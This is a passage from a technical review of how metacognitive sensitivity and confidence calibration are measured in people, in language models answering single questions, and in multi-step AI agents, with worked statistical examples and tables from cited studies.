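The uncorrected measures depend very strongly on difficulty. Division removes most of the effect but slightly overcorrects. Subtraction overcorrects more, and Rahnev advises against using it for this purpose. The measures from process models also depended little on difficulty, with a Cohen's d of −0.29 for meta-noise and 0.06 for meta-uncertainty. But the same change produces a smaller Cohen's d when a measure is noisier, because its standard deviation is larger, and meta-uncertainty was the noisiest of the seventeen measures.

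*Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) uses an extreme case to explain why subtraction fails. A person who picks confidence ratings at random has a meta-d′ of zero on any task, so her M-diff is −1 when d′ is 1 and −3 when d′ is 3. She knows equally little about her accuracy in both cases, but M-diff makes her look three times worse on the easier task. Her M-ratio is correctly zero on both tasks.

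Guggenmos also looked at a much wider range of experiments, including tests of memory, using the Confidence Database, which then held 145 studies. He included the 1,757 people who had completed at least 400 two-choice trials with a d′ above 0.5. He calculated d′ from one half of each person's trials and the M-ratio from the other half, because d′ is the denominator of the M-ratio. If both came from the same trials, luck that inflated someone's d′ would also lower their M-ratio, and the two would seem related even if they weren't.

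The M-ratio, typically about 0.8, still fell by 0.08 for each extra unit of d′, and M-diff fell by 0.17. Taking the logarithm of the M-ratio removed the trend within studies, but a weak negative correlation remained across all participants pooled together. A popular method that pulls each person's estimate towards the group average steepened the trend to −0.19 per unit of d′.

Part of this decline could be real. Guggenmos suggests that people who put more effort into the task may have less effort left for judging their confidence. He also considers the opposite, that people who are good at the task tend to have better metacognition, in which case the measure's own bias is larger than the slope suggests. These explanations are less convincing for Rahnev's results, because he compared the same people on easier and harder versions of an image and his ratio measures also fell. Guggenmos also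 describes an experiment by Bang and colleagues in which people's metacognitive efficiency fell as several days of practice made them better at a visual task.

When performance is close to chance, the M-ratio becomes unstable. Even among the people with at least 400 trials, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. Rahnev recommends tasks with a d′ above 1, which corresponds to about 69% accuracy.

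Experimenters often try to avoid this problem by equalizing performance with a staircase, which makes the task harder after correct answers and easier after mistakes. But this mixes easy and hard trials, so people can get a good metacognition score simply by being more confident on the easy ones. Guggenmos gives the example of patients whose attention wanders more than that of healthy volunteers. The staircase would adjust more for them, so their trials would vary more in difficulty and their metacognition would look better than it is. A single fixed difficulty avoids this but lets performance differ between people again, and Guggenmos concludes that no all-purpose solution exists.

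### The tendency to be confident

To test whether the measures depend on metacognitive bias, Rahnev used a method from Xue and colleagues that recodes the same confidence ratings in two ways. Merging the two lowest levels of a four-point scale gives a three-point scale with a low average rating, and merging the two highest gives one with a high average. The person and her answers are the same in both versions, so a measure that doesn't depend on bias should give the same value for each.

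Meta-d′, AUROC2, phi and the difference in mean confidence were all higher in the high-confidence version, with effects between 0.44 and 0.81. Gamma was lower, with an effect of −0.61. The ratio versions changed less, with effects of 0.27 for the M-ratio, 0.09 for the AUROC2 ratio and close to zero for the gamma ratio.

Some of this is built into the measures. For the ideal observer from the previous section, merging the two lowest confidence levels gives an AUROC2 of 0.74 and a gamma of 0.78, and merging the two highest gives 0.77 and 0.71. Rahnev found the same pattern. The ideal observer's meta-d′ is 2 either way, but in real people it rises, which suggests that they don't form their confidence as the model assumes.

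Response bias seemed to matter less. In the sixth dataset, the experimenters changed the odds and the rewards to push people towards one answer. This shifted people's decision criteria considerably, but none of the seventeen measures changed significantly. Rahnev calls the result preliminary because only ten people took part and they had only two confidence levels to choose from.

### Reliability within a day and between days

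A measure might pass all these tests and still be too noisy to be informative about a particular person. One check is split-half reliability, the correlation across people between scores from odd-numbered and even-numbered trials. Another is test-retest reliability, which compares scores from different days. Rahnev measured test-retest reliability with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if each person's score stays the same from day to day and close to 0 if one person's scores are no more alike than those of two different people.

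| Trials per score | Split-half, average of 17 measures | Test-retest, M-ratio | Test-retest, difference in mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

Rahnev takes 100 trials as a rough minimum, based on the split-half figures. But the rise from 0.42 at 50 trials to 0.86 at 100 is surprisingly steep. The standard Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how lengthening a test changes its reliability, gives only about 0.60 at 100 trials.

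Guggenmos found much lower split-half correlations for the M-ratio: 0.6 or less below 400 trials, about 0.7 between 400 and 600, and about 0.85 between 600 and 800. (He calls this test-retest reliability, but for the real data he compared alternate trials.) Rahnev attributes the difference to the variety of studies Guggenmos used, many of which combine several conditions. Rahnev analysed one condition at a time, so if he is right, his own figures are a best case.

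Reliability depends as much on people's accuracy as on the number of trials. In Guggenmos's simulations, scores from 400 to 600 trials had a reliability of about 0.8 at 80% accuracy, but only about 0.4 at 60% accuracy, where even 1,000 trials raised it only to 0.6. Reliability also depended on how people reported confidence. Across the real studies, it averaged 0.83 when people gave their answer and confidence in a single response, and 0.51 when they rated their confidence afterwards.

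Test-retest reliability was far lower. Even at 400 trials, none of the twelve ratio, difference and process-model measures reached 0.5, the level below which many researchers consider reliability poor. If the split-half figures are right, noise within a session can't be the main reason. Either metacognitive ability changes from day to day, or the corrected measures are affected by something else that does. That is unlikely to be overall confidence, because average confidence was very stable, with a reliability above 0.86. These results come from one online experiment with 70 people, but Rahnev notes that an earlier study of 25 people also found low test-retest reliability for the M-ratio.

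The uncorrected measures look better, but perhaps only because they depend so much on task performance. The test-retest reliability of d′ was 0.84 at 400 trials, so a measure that partly tracks d′ will seem stable as well. The same problem affects studies of whether metacognition is a general ability. According to *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, uncorrected measures such as gamma and AUROC2 can produce spurious correlations between different kinds of task. Someone who does well at both a memory test and a visual test may seem to have good metacognition in both just because she found them easy.

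The poor test-retest reliability is a serious obstacle when researchers want to rank people or relate their metacognition to something that hardly changes, such as brain structure. For these studies, Rahnev recommends at least 400 trials per person. Poor reliability matters less when the same people do a task under two conditions, because that comparison doesn't require stable differences between people.

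### Should researchers keep using the M-ratio?

The M-ratio became the standard measure because researchers believed it was independent of performance and bias, but several papers have since criticised it for not being fully independent of them. Rahnev replies that the critics rarely ran the same tests on the alternatives. When he did, no measure clearly beat the M-ratio. Meta-noise and the ratio versions of gamma and phi did about as well, and every other measure was worse in at least one important respect. He expects measures based on process models to replace the M-ratio eventually, but for now he would keep it as the default and use meta-noise or meta-uncertainty to check results that might depend on performance or bias.

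*Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence* (2026) used simulations to show that the M-ratio needs a theory of how confidence arises, although researchers often treat it as if it didn't. The M-ratio was independent of d′ and of the decision and confidence criteria under only one model. In that model, one sample of evidence determines the answer and a separate sample determines the confidence. The second sample comes from a normal distribution with its own d′ (the meta-d′), cut off so that the sample can't contradict the answer.

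The simulations also covered five other models. Under each, for at least some settings, the M-ratio depended on performance or on the criteria. With settings fitted to real experiments, the M-ratio's correlations with performance and the criteria ranged from negligible to very large. Two conditions can therefore differ in M-ratio even if people are equally good at judging their own accuracy in both.

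Whether this matters in practice depends on how well the two-sample model describes people, and the evidence so far is unfavourable. In *A Comprehensive Comparison of Static Models of Perceptual Confidence*, Rausch compared it with ten alternatives on thirteen experiments, and at least one alternative fitted better in each one. He calls the field's reliance on the M-ratio "misplaced", but his conference abstract doesn't report how much better the alternatives fitted, and a model can be wrong without distorting the M-ratio much.

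There is no agreed replacement either. In Rausch's comparison, the model that best fitted judgments of tilted stripes was one in which confidence also depends on how clearly the person saw the image, while ordinary signal detection theory best fitted comparisons of numbers of dots. In Shekhar (2023), the model behind meta-noise fitted two experiments best, and another model best fitted the third. Combining the meta-noise model with a visibility model gave a better fit than either alone in all three experiments.

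New models continue to appear. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* offers one whose noise parameters are reportedly independent of performance. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* proposes another, on the grounds that it is still unclear how to define and measure the efficiency of confidence judgements.

Rahnev and the critics can both be right, because the M-ratio may be as good as any available measure and still mislead when two groups differ in performance. He measured a small effect of difficulty (−0.18) in people judging simple images, but the simulations show that the effect could be much larger if confidence arises in some other way. The measure therefore needs to be tested separately on each new kind of task or subject. Rahnev expects his results to extend to memory, learning and problem solving but says this still needs confirmation.

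## Tests on single answers of language models

Human data are noisy because trials are scarce. Rahnev recommends at least 400 trials for ranking people, whereas researchers can easily collect 10,000 from a language model. The resulting scores are precise, but they could still measure something other than metacognitive sensitivity.

### Two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean used a design close to that of the human experiments. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks with two possible answers each. The tasks were to determine whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it. The model saw each sentence in a new conversation and gave an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Each model classified 20,000 sentences in the sentiment task and 10,000 in each of the other two.

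| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
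| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The M-ratios lie on either side of 0.8, the typical value for people. All nine are reliably below 1, which means the models' confidence ratings did not reflect all the evidence behind their answers.

Servajean and Servajean use these results to argue for using meta-d′, which they call the gold standard in psychology, wherever the task allows it. Within a task, the M-ratio and AUROC2 mostly rank the models alike. Across tasks, AUROC2 tends to follow d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9 (1 would mean identical orders). GPT-5's AUROC2 drops from 0.87 for sentiment to 0.73 for speech or writing, while its M-ratio hardly changes. DeepSeek's confidence on sentiment is better than Mistral's on speech or writing by AUROC2 (0.80 against 0.67) but worse by M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Servajean and Servajean also mention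 Rahnev's ratio version of AUROC2 and a model-free alternative from information theory, but test neither.

Differences in d′ probably explain only part of the low AUROC2 values. Outside the sentiment task, Mistral used essentially two of the five confidence levels, and ties pull AUROC2 towards 0.5. An ideal observer with a d′ of 0.86 and an infinitely fine confidence scale would score 0.64, but Mistral scored only 0.55 on the missing "the". This is another argument for meta-d′, which in theory doesn't depend on how a model uses the scale. But GPT-5's steady M-ratio doesn't prove that the measure is correct, because nobody knows whether GPT-5 is equally good at judging its answers in all three tasks.

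### What stands in for the participant and the evidence

The participant, the trial and the noisy evidence of the human experiments have no exact counterparts in a language model.

The participant in these tests is a model together with its prompt and settings. GPT-5's M-ratio for sentiment has a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.89, but that interval reflects only uncertainty from the choice of sentences. A different prompt or amount of reasoning might produce a value well outside it. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Sha and colleagues in which long written reasoning improved models' accuracy but made it harder for them to assess their own answers.

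Dependence between trials is less of a problem with language models than with people, because a model that starts a new conversation for each question can't get tired or remember its last answer.

The evidence is the hardest part to match between people and models. For people, the bell curves of signal detection theory describe noise in perception. A model can run at temperature zero, a setting that removes the randomness from its choice of words, and should then give the same answer every time. The spread in the bell curves must come from differences between sentences, since some are plainly positive and others are ambiguous. Mixing easy and hard trials inflates people's scores in staircase experiments. A model could likewise get a high M-ratio by giving low confidence to sentences that look ambiguous, without detecting anything about how it reached its answer.

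### The dispute over open questions

Open questions such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" don't offer two options, so the usual d′ doesn't apply. Servajean and Servajean say that researchers can still apply meta-d′ by relabelling each answer as "correct" or "incorrect", but that some of its assumptions may then fail.

Cacioli argues that relabelling defeats the purpose of the M-ratio. In a two-choice task, comparing d′ with meta-d′ is informative because d′ comes from the decisions and meta-d′ comes from the confidence ratings. Relabelling treats correct and incorrect answers as the two stimuli, and high and low confidence as the two responses, so both measures come from the confidence ratings. Suppose one model's confidence separates its right and wrong answers by 0.3 standard deviations and another's by 2. If the bell curves have equal width, both models get an M-ratio of 1, although the second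 model's confidence is far more useful.

An earlier version of Cacioli's paper used the M-ratio in this way. He later found that those M-ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the relative widths of the two bell curves, so they reflected the shape of the confidence distribution rather than the quality of the model's self-assessment.

The same objection seems to apply to *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), a study of confidence scales. It reports M-ratios for multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems, but its formulas calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from how often correct and incorrect answers receive high confidence.

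One way to keep using the M-ratio is to change the questions. Liu and colleagues describe a method by Wang and colleagues that turns multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones before computing a similar ratio. The conversion satisfies the theory behind the M-ratio but limits which tasks researchers can study.

Another option is to drop the correction for task performance. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answer. They calculated type 2 d′, counting "yes" as high confidence. (Liu and colleagues mistakenly describe this as an estimate of meta-d′.) The measure depends on how readily a model says "yes", although Park and colleagues present it as a way to control for response bias.

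Their comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash shows how much a model's rate of "yes" answers can affect its score. Both models answered about 93% of the questions correctly. Claude said "yes" 82% of the time and scored 0.95, while Gemini said "yes" 96% of the time and scored 0.68. According to signal detection theory, an ideal observer with 93% accuracy would score about 1.75 at Claude's rate and about 1.30 at Gemini's. That drop of about 26% is close to the 28% difference between the two models' scores. This calculation borrows the two-choice model, so it is only a rough guide, but Gemini may be little worse than Claude at recognising what it knows.

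### An information measure for trivia questions

Cacioli's own solution is the information ratio meta-I₂ᵣ, the share of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the model's confidence removes. He applied it to four small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions.

He did not ask the models how confident they were. He used the average log-probability of the tokens (words or parts of words) in each answer,

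NLP = (1/L) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where L is the number of tokens. If an answer consists of two tokens to which the model gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the average corresponds to a probability of 0.6 per token. Cacioli describes this as a measure of fluency, and it may differ from what the model would say if asked.

| Model | Accuracy on TriviaQA | Information ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
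| Llama-3-8B, base version | 48% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct version | 58% | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 56% | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63% | 0.15 | 0.76 |

To test whether the measure has practical value, Cacioli kept only the most confident half of each model's answers. Accuracy rose by 26.3 percentage points for the base version of Llama, 24.4 for the instruct version and 17.4 for Gemma. Ranking the four models by information ratio gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy gain (a rank correlation of 1.00). An earlier version of the paper reported a correlation of 0.80.

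This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because four models can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a perfect match has a 1 in 24 chance of arising by luck. AUROC2 puts the models in the same order, so it predicts the order of the gains equally well. The result also depends on how we measure the gain. Base Llama could have gained at most 47.8 points and achieved 55% of that. Instruct Llama started from a higher accuracy, so it could have gained at most 41.6 points, and it achieved 59% of that. Measured as a share of the possible gain, instruct Llama benefited more from its confidence than base Llama did, whereas the information ratio ranks them the other way round.

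Changing the temperature gave a more encouraging result. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered every model's accuracy but changed the information ratio by less than 0.03 for three of the four models. The fourth, base Llama, had a ratio that varied by 0.10. This test resembles Rahnev's comparison of easy and hard images, in which the uncorrected measures changed a great deal.

The measure was much less stable when Cacioli corrected the verdicts on the answers. His original marking program often rejected correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences. He compared it with 1,200 human verdicts and found that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. Fixing this raised Mistral's accuracy from 43% to 56% and lowered its information ratio from 0.33 to 0.21, which moved it from first place to third. The earlier version of the paper had also reported that more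 accurate models have less informative confidence, with a rank correlation of −1.00. The current version reports −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions. Human judges accepted 18% of a sample of the answers that the improved program still rejects.

### Changing the confidence scale

Dai and Wang tested whether language models can express the same confidence on different scales, for example by reporting 80% confidence as 80 out of 100 or 16 out of 20. They used about 3,100 questions covering general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. The table gives the M-ratios for five of the scales.

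| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 | 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The scale affects the M-ratio about as much as the model does. GPT-5.2 has a lower M-ratio on the 60–100 scale than four of the other five models have on the 0–100 scale, so comparing M-ratios from studies with different scales could easily lead to the wrong conclusion. But the order of the models is the same on four of the scales in the table and changes only slightly on the 60–100 scale, so comparisons between models seem fairly safe if every model uses the same scale.

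Part of the explanation is that models reuse a few numbers. On the 0–100 scale, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. When the scale started at 60, the models' ratings clustered even closer to the top. On the 3–38 scale, 21% of Qwen3-30B's ratings were well outside the permitted range.

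The way Dai and Wang calculate the M-ratio may explain some of the rest. They convert each rating to a number between 0 and 1 and count it as high confidence if it exceeds a fixed cutoff of 0.9 or 0.95. A rating of 95 becomes 0.95 on the 0–100 scale, which is above the lower cutoff, but 0.875 on the 60–100 scale, which is below it. GPT-5.2's most common rating is 95, so changing the scale could move a large share of its answers from high to low confidence even if its ratings stayed the same. Dai and Wang recommend a 0–20 scale, but we can't tell from these M-ratios how much of its advantage comes from better ratings and how much from where the cutoff falls.

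### Compressing the model

Developers often quantise a model, which means storing its parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory. This usually reduces accuracy only slightly. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) tested an instruction-tuned Llama model on the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16-bit precision and in a compressed format of roughly 5 bits per parameter.

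| Subject | d′, compressed | d′, 16-bit | M-ratio, compressed | M-ratio, 16-bit | AUROC2, compressed | AUROC2, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.37 | 0.46 | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Geography | 0.41 | 0.65 | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| History | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Arts | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Arts went from having the lowest M-ratio of any subject in one format to having the highest in the other. The rank correlation between the subjects' M-ratios in the two formats was 0.00, while AUROC2 ranked the subjects in the same order both times. Cacioli concludes that compression changes d′ by different amounts in different subjects, so dividing by d′ changes their ranking. He recommends AUROC2 for any diagnosis that has to hold across formats.

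The M-ratios may be too noisy to support a conclusion about compression. Every d′ in the table is below 1, the minimum that Rahnev recommends. When Cacioli compared two retrained versions of the model on science questions, the 95% interval for the difference in meta-d′ ran from −0.46 to 0.42. At a d′ of 0.46, an error of that size changes the M-ratio by about 1. The compressed model's M-ratio for science also differed between question sets at the same precision. It was 0.79 on an earlier set, the lowest of the four subjects, and 1.35 on the new set, the highest. Cacioli has since stopped using the M-ratio for open-ended questions like these.

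AUROC2 looks more stable, but the test covered only one model and four subjects. At 16 bits, history and geography differed by only 0.004, so their order could easily have been different.

### Letting models decline to answer

Favourite numbers and awkward scales matter less if researchers watch what a model does when it can avoid a question. Psychologists developed such tests for animals, which can't state their confidence. Liu and colleagues describe two games that Ackerman adapted for language models in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025). In the Delegate Game, a model chooses which questions to answer and which to delegate. In the Second Chance Game, it gets another attempt at a question, and Ackerman checks whether it changes to the option it originally considered second most likely.

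A model could do well at the Delegate Game by delegating questions that merely look hard. Ackerman designed the game to discourage this and also checked for it statistically. He measured how closely the model's decisions to answer tracked its original uncertainty (how widely it spread its probability over the options) after controlling for superficial signs of difficulty. He did the same for the model's stated confidence, to see which better reflected that uncertainty. According to Liu and colleagues, the games show that models can sometimes anticipate their own answers and act on their confidence, but this ability may depend on the task.

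In a simpler test, Park and colleagues trained small models to say "yes" when they knew an answer and "no" when they didn't. They then told the models to reply "I don't know" if they were unsure, an instruction absent from the training. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of appropriate responses (answering correctly or declining when it didn't know) rose from 60% to 78%. This share can be misleading, because before training the model knew only 36% of the answers and could have scored at least 64% by always declining. But the model's AUROC also rose, from 0.60 to about 0.75, which a general tendency to decline can't explain.

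They also tested whether this skill depended on recognising familiar topics. They taught a smaller model facts about invented events, then used only ordinary trivia to train it to judge its own knowledge. Its type 2 d′ for the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

To look for signs of self-knowledge in how models respond to risk, Servajean and Servajean repeated their two-choice tasks without confidence ratings and warned the models that one answer carried a high risk. In the speech-or-writing task, GPT-5's decision criterion moved from −0.13 to −1.21 when one answer was risky and to 1.00 when the other was, so it gave the risky answer less often. DeepSeek's criterion moved less, from 0.05 to −0.43 or 0.23.

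A model could also avoid the risky answer without any self-knowledge by switching some of its answers at random, but its d′ would then fall. If an observer with a d′ of 2 switched half of her "right" answers to "left" at random, her d′ would drop to about 1.2. If she switched only the answers for which her evidence was weakest, her d′ would stay at 2. Servajean and Servajean found no clear change in d′ in 23 of the 27 comparisons between risk conditions, which suggests that the models mostly switched the answers they had least evidence for. The result is less clear for GPT-5, which accounted for three of the four exceptions, with changes in d′ of up to 41%.

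## What the mathematics says about chains of actions

The language models in the previous section received each question in a new conversation, so one answer could not affect the next. An agent chooses each action based on everything it has already done, and the websites it uses react to those actions. This puts all the assumptions behind the single-decision measures in doubt.

| Assumption | In a chain of actions |
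|---|---|
| Two response options | The agent usually has many possible actions, and several may be good |
| A known correct answer for each trial | Whether an action was correct depends on how we define a correct step |
| Independent trials | Later actions build on earlier ones, and all of them share one outcome |
| Stable criteria | "90%" may mean something different at step 2 and at step 40 |
| Confidence refers to the decision just made | Outcome confidence is also a forecast about actions the agent hasn't chosen yet |

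The lack of two options is the least serious problem, because AUROC doesn't need them. Dependence between steps is more serious, and it affects both calibration and sensitivity.

### Calibrated steps and miscalibrated trajectories

Suppose an agent states its confidence in each action, and these numbers are perfectly calibrated. It is tempting to multiply them to get the chance that the whole task will succeed. Lin and colleagues show that the result can be badly wrong, using two definitions of calibration. Step confidence c_t is calibrated if

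Pr(Y_t = 1 | c_t = p) = p,

where Y_t is 1 if step t was correct. Outcome confidence, which they write as R̂(h_t), is calibrated if

Pr(Y = 1 | R̂(h_t) = r) = r at every step t separately.

The last three words matter because errors at different steps can cancel out. For example, an agent might always state 70% confidence. Of 400 attempts that reach step 2, 75% end in success, and of the 200 still running at step 8, 60% do. The success rate across all 600 statements is 70%, so the agent looks perfectly calibrated, although its confidence is too low at step 2 and too high at step 8.

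In Lin and colleagues' counterexample, an agent takes two steps, both of which must succeed. A single hidden toss of a fair coin decides both outcomes. Each step succeeds half the time, so the agent is perfectly calibrated at each step if it always states 50%.

| How the coin decides | Product of the two confidences | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps succeed on heads | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Step 1 succeeds on heads, step 2 on tails | 1/4 | 0 |

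The agent states the same numbers in both cases and is right equally often at each step. Only the relationship between the steps differs. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the two steps and ρ is the correlation between their successes, then

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

For the coin this is ¼ + ¼ρ, which gives ½ when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1. The possible range is narrower when each step succeeds 90% of the time. The chance that both succeed is then 81% if the steps are independent and 85.5% if ρ is 0.5, and it is always between 80% and 90%.

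With three or more steps, even the correlations between pairs of steps don't determine how often the whole chain succeeds. For example, two fair coins are tossed, and step 1 succeeds if the first lands heads, step 2 if the second lands heads, and step 3 if they match. Any two of these steps are independent. Multiplying the three success rates gives a one in eight chance that all three succeed, but the actual chance is one in four. If step 3 instead succeeds when the coins differ, any two steps are still independent, but the three never all succeed.

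### Twenty steps at 95%

There is a product that always gives the right answer, provided that the task succeeds exactly when every step does. It uses the chance that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did:

R = Pr(Y₁ = 1) × Pr(Y₂ = 1 | Y₁ = 1) × … × Pr(Y_T = 1 | Y₁ = … = Y_{T−1} = 1).

R is the probability that the whole task succeeds. If a single coin flip makes both steps succeed or both fail, R is the product of ½ for step 1 and 1 for step 2, because step 2 is certain to succeed if step 1 did.

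If the steps are independent, the conditions make no difference and the steps' success probabilities can simply be multiplied. Twenty independent steps at 95% give an overall chance of success of 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. For steps at 99%, Lin and colleagues give an overall chance of about 90% after 10 steps, 61% after 50 and 37% after 100. Such figures depend heavily on independence, though people often cite them to explain why long tasks are hard for agents. The following agents all get 95% of their steps right on 20-step tasks.

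| How the errors fall | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| Every attempt contains exactly one error | 0% |
| Errors are independent | 36% |
| Half of the tasks are easy (100% of steps correct) and half are hard (90%) | 56% |
| All the errors fall in the same 5% of attempts | 95% |

For the agent with easy and hard tasks, the correlation between any two steps is only about 0.05, yet the success rate is 20 percentage points higher than it would be if the steps were independent.

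Lin and colleagues derive a formula for how much dependence matters. Let p_k be the overall success rate of step k, q_k its success rate when every earlier step was correct, R_{k−1} the probability that every earlier step was correct, and ρ_k the correlation between success at step k and an error-free start. Then

q_k − p_k = ρ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) √((1 − R_{k−1}) / R_{k−1}).

The difference between R and the product of the p_k is at most the sum of the absolute values of these gaps. The last factor grows as fewer attempts remain error-free. It is 0.33 when 90% of attempts are still error-free and 3 when only 10% are, so the same correlation has nine times the effect.

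The formula is less useful as a practical guarantee. In Lin and colleagues' example of 20 steps with a 90% success rate, a correlation of about 0.13 makes the sum exceed 1, the most that two probabilities can differ, so the formula rules nothing out. Lin and colleagues found positive correlations in agents performing simulated household tasks, so it isn't safe to assume independence.

Real agents may also be miscalibrated at each step, which is a separate source of error. Suppose the agent with easy and hard tasks states 98% confidence at every step but is right only 95% of the time. Overconfidence raises the product of its confidences from 0.36 to 0.67, while dependence between steps raises its true success rate from 0.36 to 0.56. The two effects partly cancel, so a product close to the observed success rate doesn't show that the step confidences are calibrated or that the steps are independent.

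### What counts as a correct step

All of this assumes we know which steps were correct. A local label records whether a step met its own goal. For a flight search, that might mean the agent entered the right cities and dates. A survival label records whether the task can still succeed after the step.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on grading mathematical reasoning, uses another kind of label, which marks whether the solution contains any error so far. It uses this label because later steps inherit any earlier mistake, which makes their individual correctness hard to define.

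The Tokyo trip shows how much the choice matters. The agent entered the wrong hotel date at step 7 and missed the error in its final check at step 10. Suppose the hotel would have changed the date at any time before the agent finished.

| Label | Steps that count as errors | AUROC of the ten confidences |
|---|---|---|
| Local: did this step meet its own goal? | 7 | 0.39 |
| Error so far: has anything gone wrong yet? | 7, 8, 9 and 10 | 0.58 |
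| Survival: can the trip still succeed? | 10 | 1.00 |
| Outcome: did the trip succeed? | All ten | Undefined |

The same ten numbers score worse than guessing under one label and perfectly under another. The perfect score is mostly an accident, because the survival label marks the step where the agent missed its last chance to fix the date, not the step where it made the mistake.

Local labels are easier to collect because a judge can often check a search or a form straight away. But a sequence of correct steps may not complete the task. In the coin example where step 2 needs tails, step 1 succeeds on heads by its local label, but heads makes step 2 certain to fail. A survival label would count step 1 as a failure whether the coin lands heads or tails. A calibrated agent would then state 0% at step 1, and the product would correctly be 0.

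Survival labels are not enough to remove the problem of non-composition, although Lin and colleagues conclude that they are. In the version where both steps succeed on heads, the survival labels are the same as the local ones. An agent that always states 50% is calibrated at each step, but the product of its confidences is ¼ when the true success rate is ½. Survival labels are always dependent, because a task that can no longer succeed stays that way. The product of the labels always equals the outcome, but the confidences multiply correctly only if each one is conditional on the task having survived so far.

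The larger drawback of survival labels is that nobody can observe them while the agent works. Researchers who grade mathematical reasoning estimate something close to them with rollouts, letting a model continue K times from a given step and checking how many continuations reach the right answer. A soft label is the share that succeed, and a hard label is 1 if at least one does. If each continuation has a 10% chance of success, eight of them produce a hard label of 1 only 57% of the time.

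The result also depends on which model continues the solution. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had two models label the steps of 1,000 solutions this way. The labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and the share was lower for longer solutions. The team also labelled nearly a million steps with eight continuations each, which took about 23,000 hours of A100 processor time.

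Rollout labels also differ from human judgements of each step. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels from seven models with human labels and found that the two matched on 61% to 67% of steps. Some wrong steps received good labels because the model later corrected itself, and some correct steps received bad labels because it later made a mistake. When the researchers discarded continuations in which a second model detected self-correction, agreement rose to between 67% and 71%.

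Xie and colleagues treat these disagreements as noise because they think a step's correctness shouldn't depend on who continues from it. That objection is fair for local labels. A survival label, however, should count a wrong step as a success if the agent can repair it, so it is reasonable to ask which agent would make the repair. Part of the disagreement therefore arises because local and survival labels measure different things.

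Rollouts are also harder to run for agents, because buying the same flight eight times to see how the trip turns out carries risks that finishing a mathematical proof eight times does not. The method therefore needs a simulation that researchers can reset to an earlier state.

### Agents that repair their errors

The rule that a task succeeds exactly when every step succeeds applies to local labels only if mistakes are permanent. Lin and colleagues state this assumption and note that agents break it when they retry a failed search or revise a plan. If the Tokyo agent had corrected the hotel date at step 10, the trip would have succeeded, but the product of its local labels would still be 0 because of the mistake at step 7.

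Repairing errors can change a chain's success rate as much as dependence between steps does. If an agent takes 20 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of being correct, and fully repairs 80% of its errors, only 1% of its steps leave an unrepaired error. Its success rate is then 0.99²⁰, or 82%, compared with 36% without repairs.

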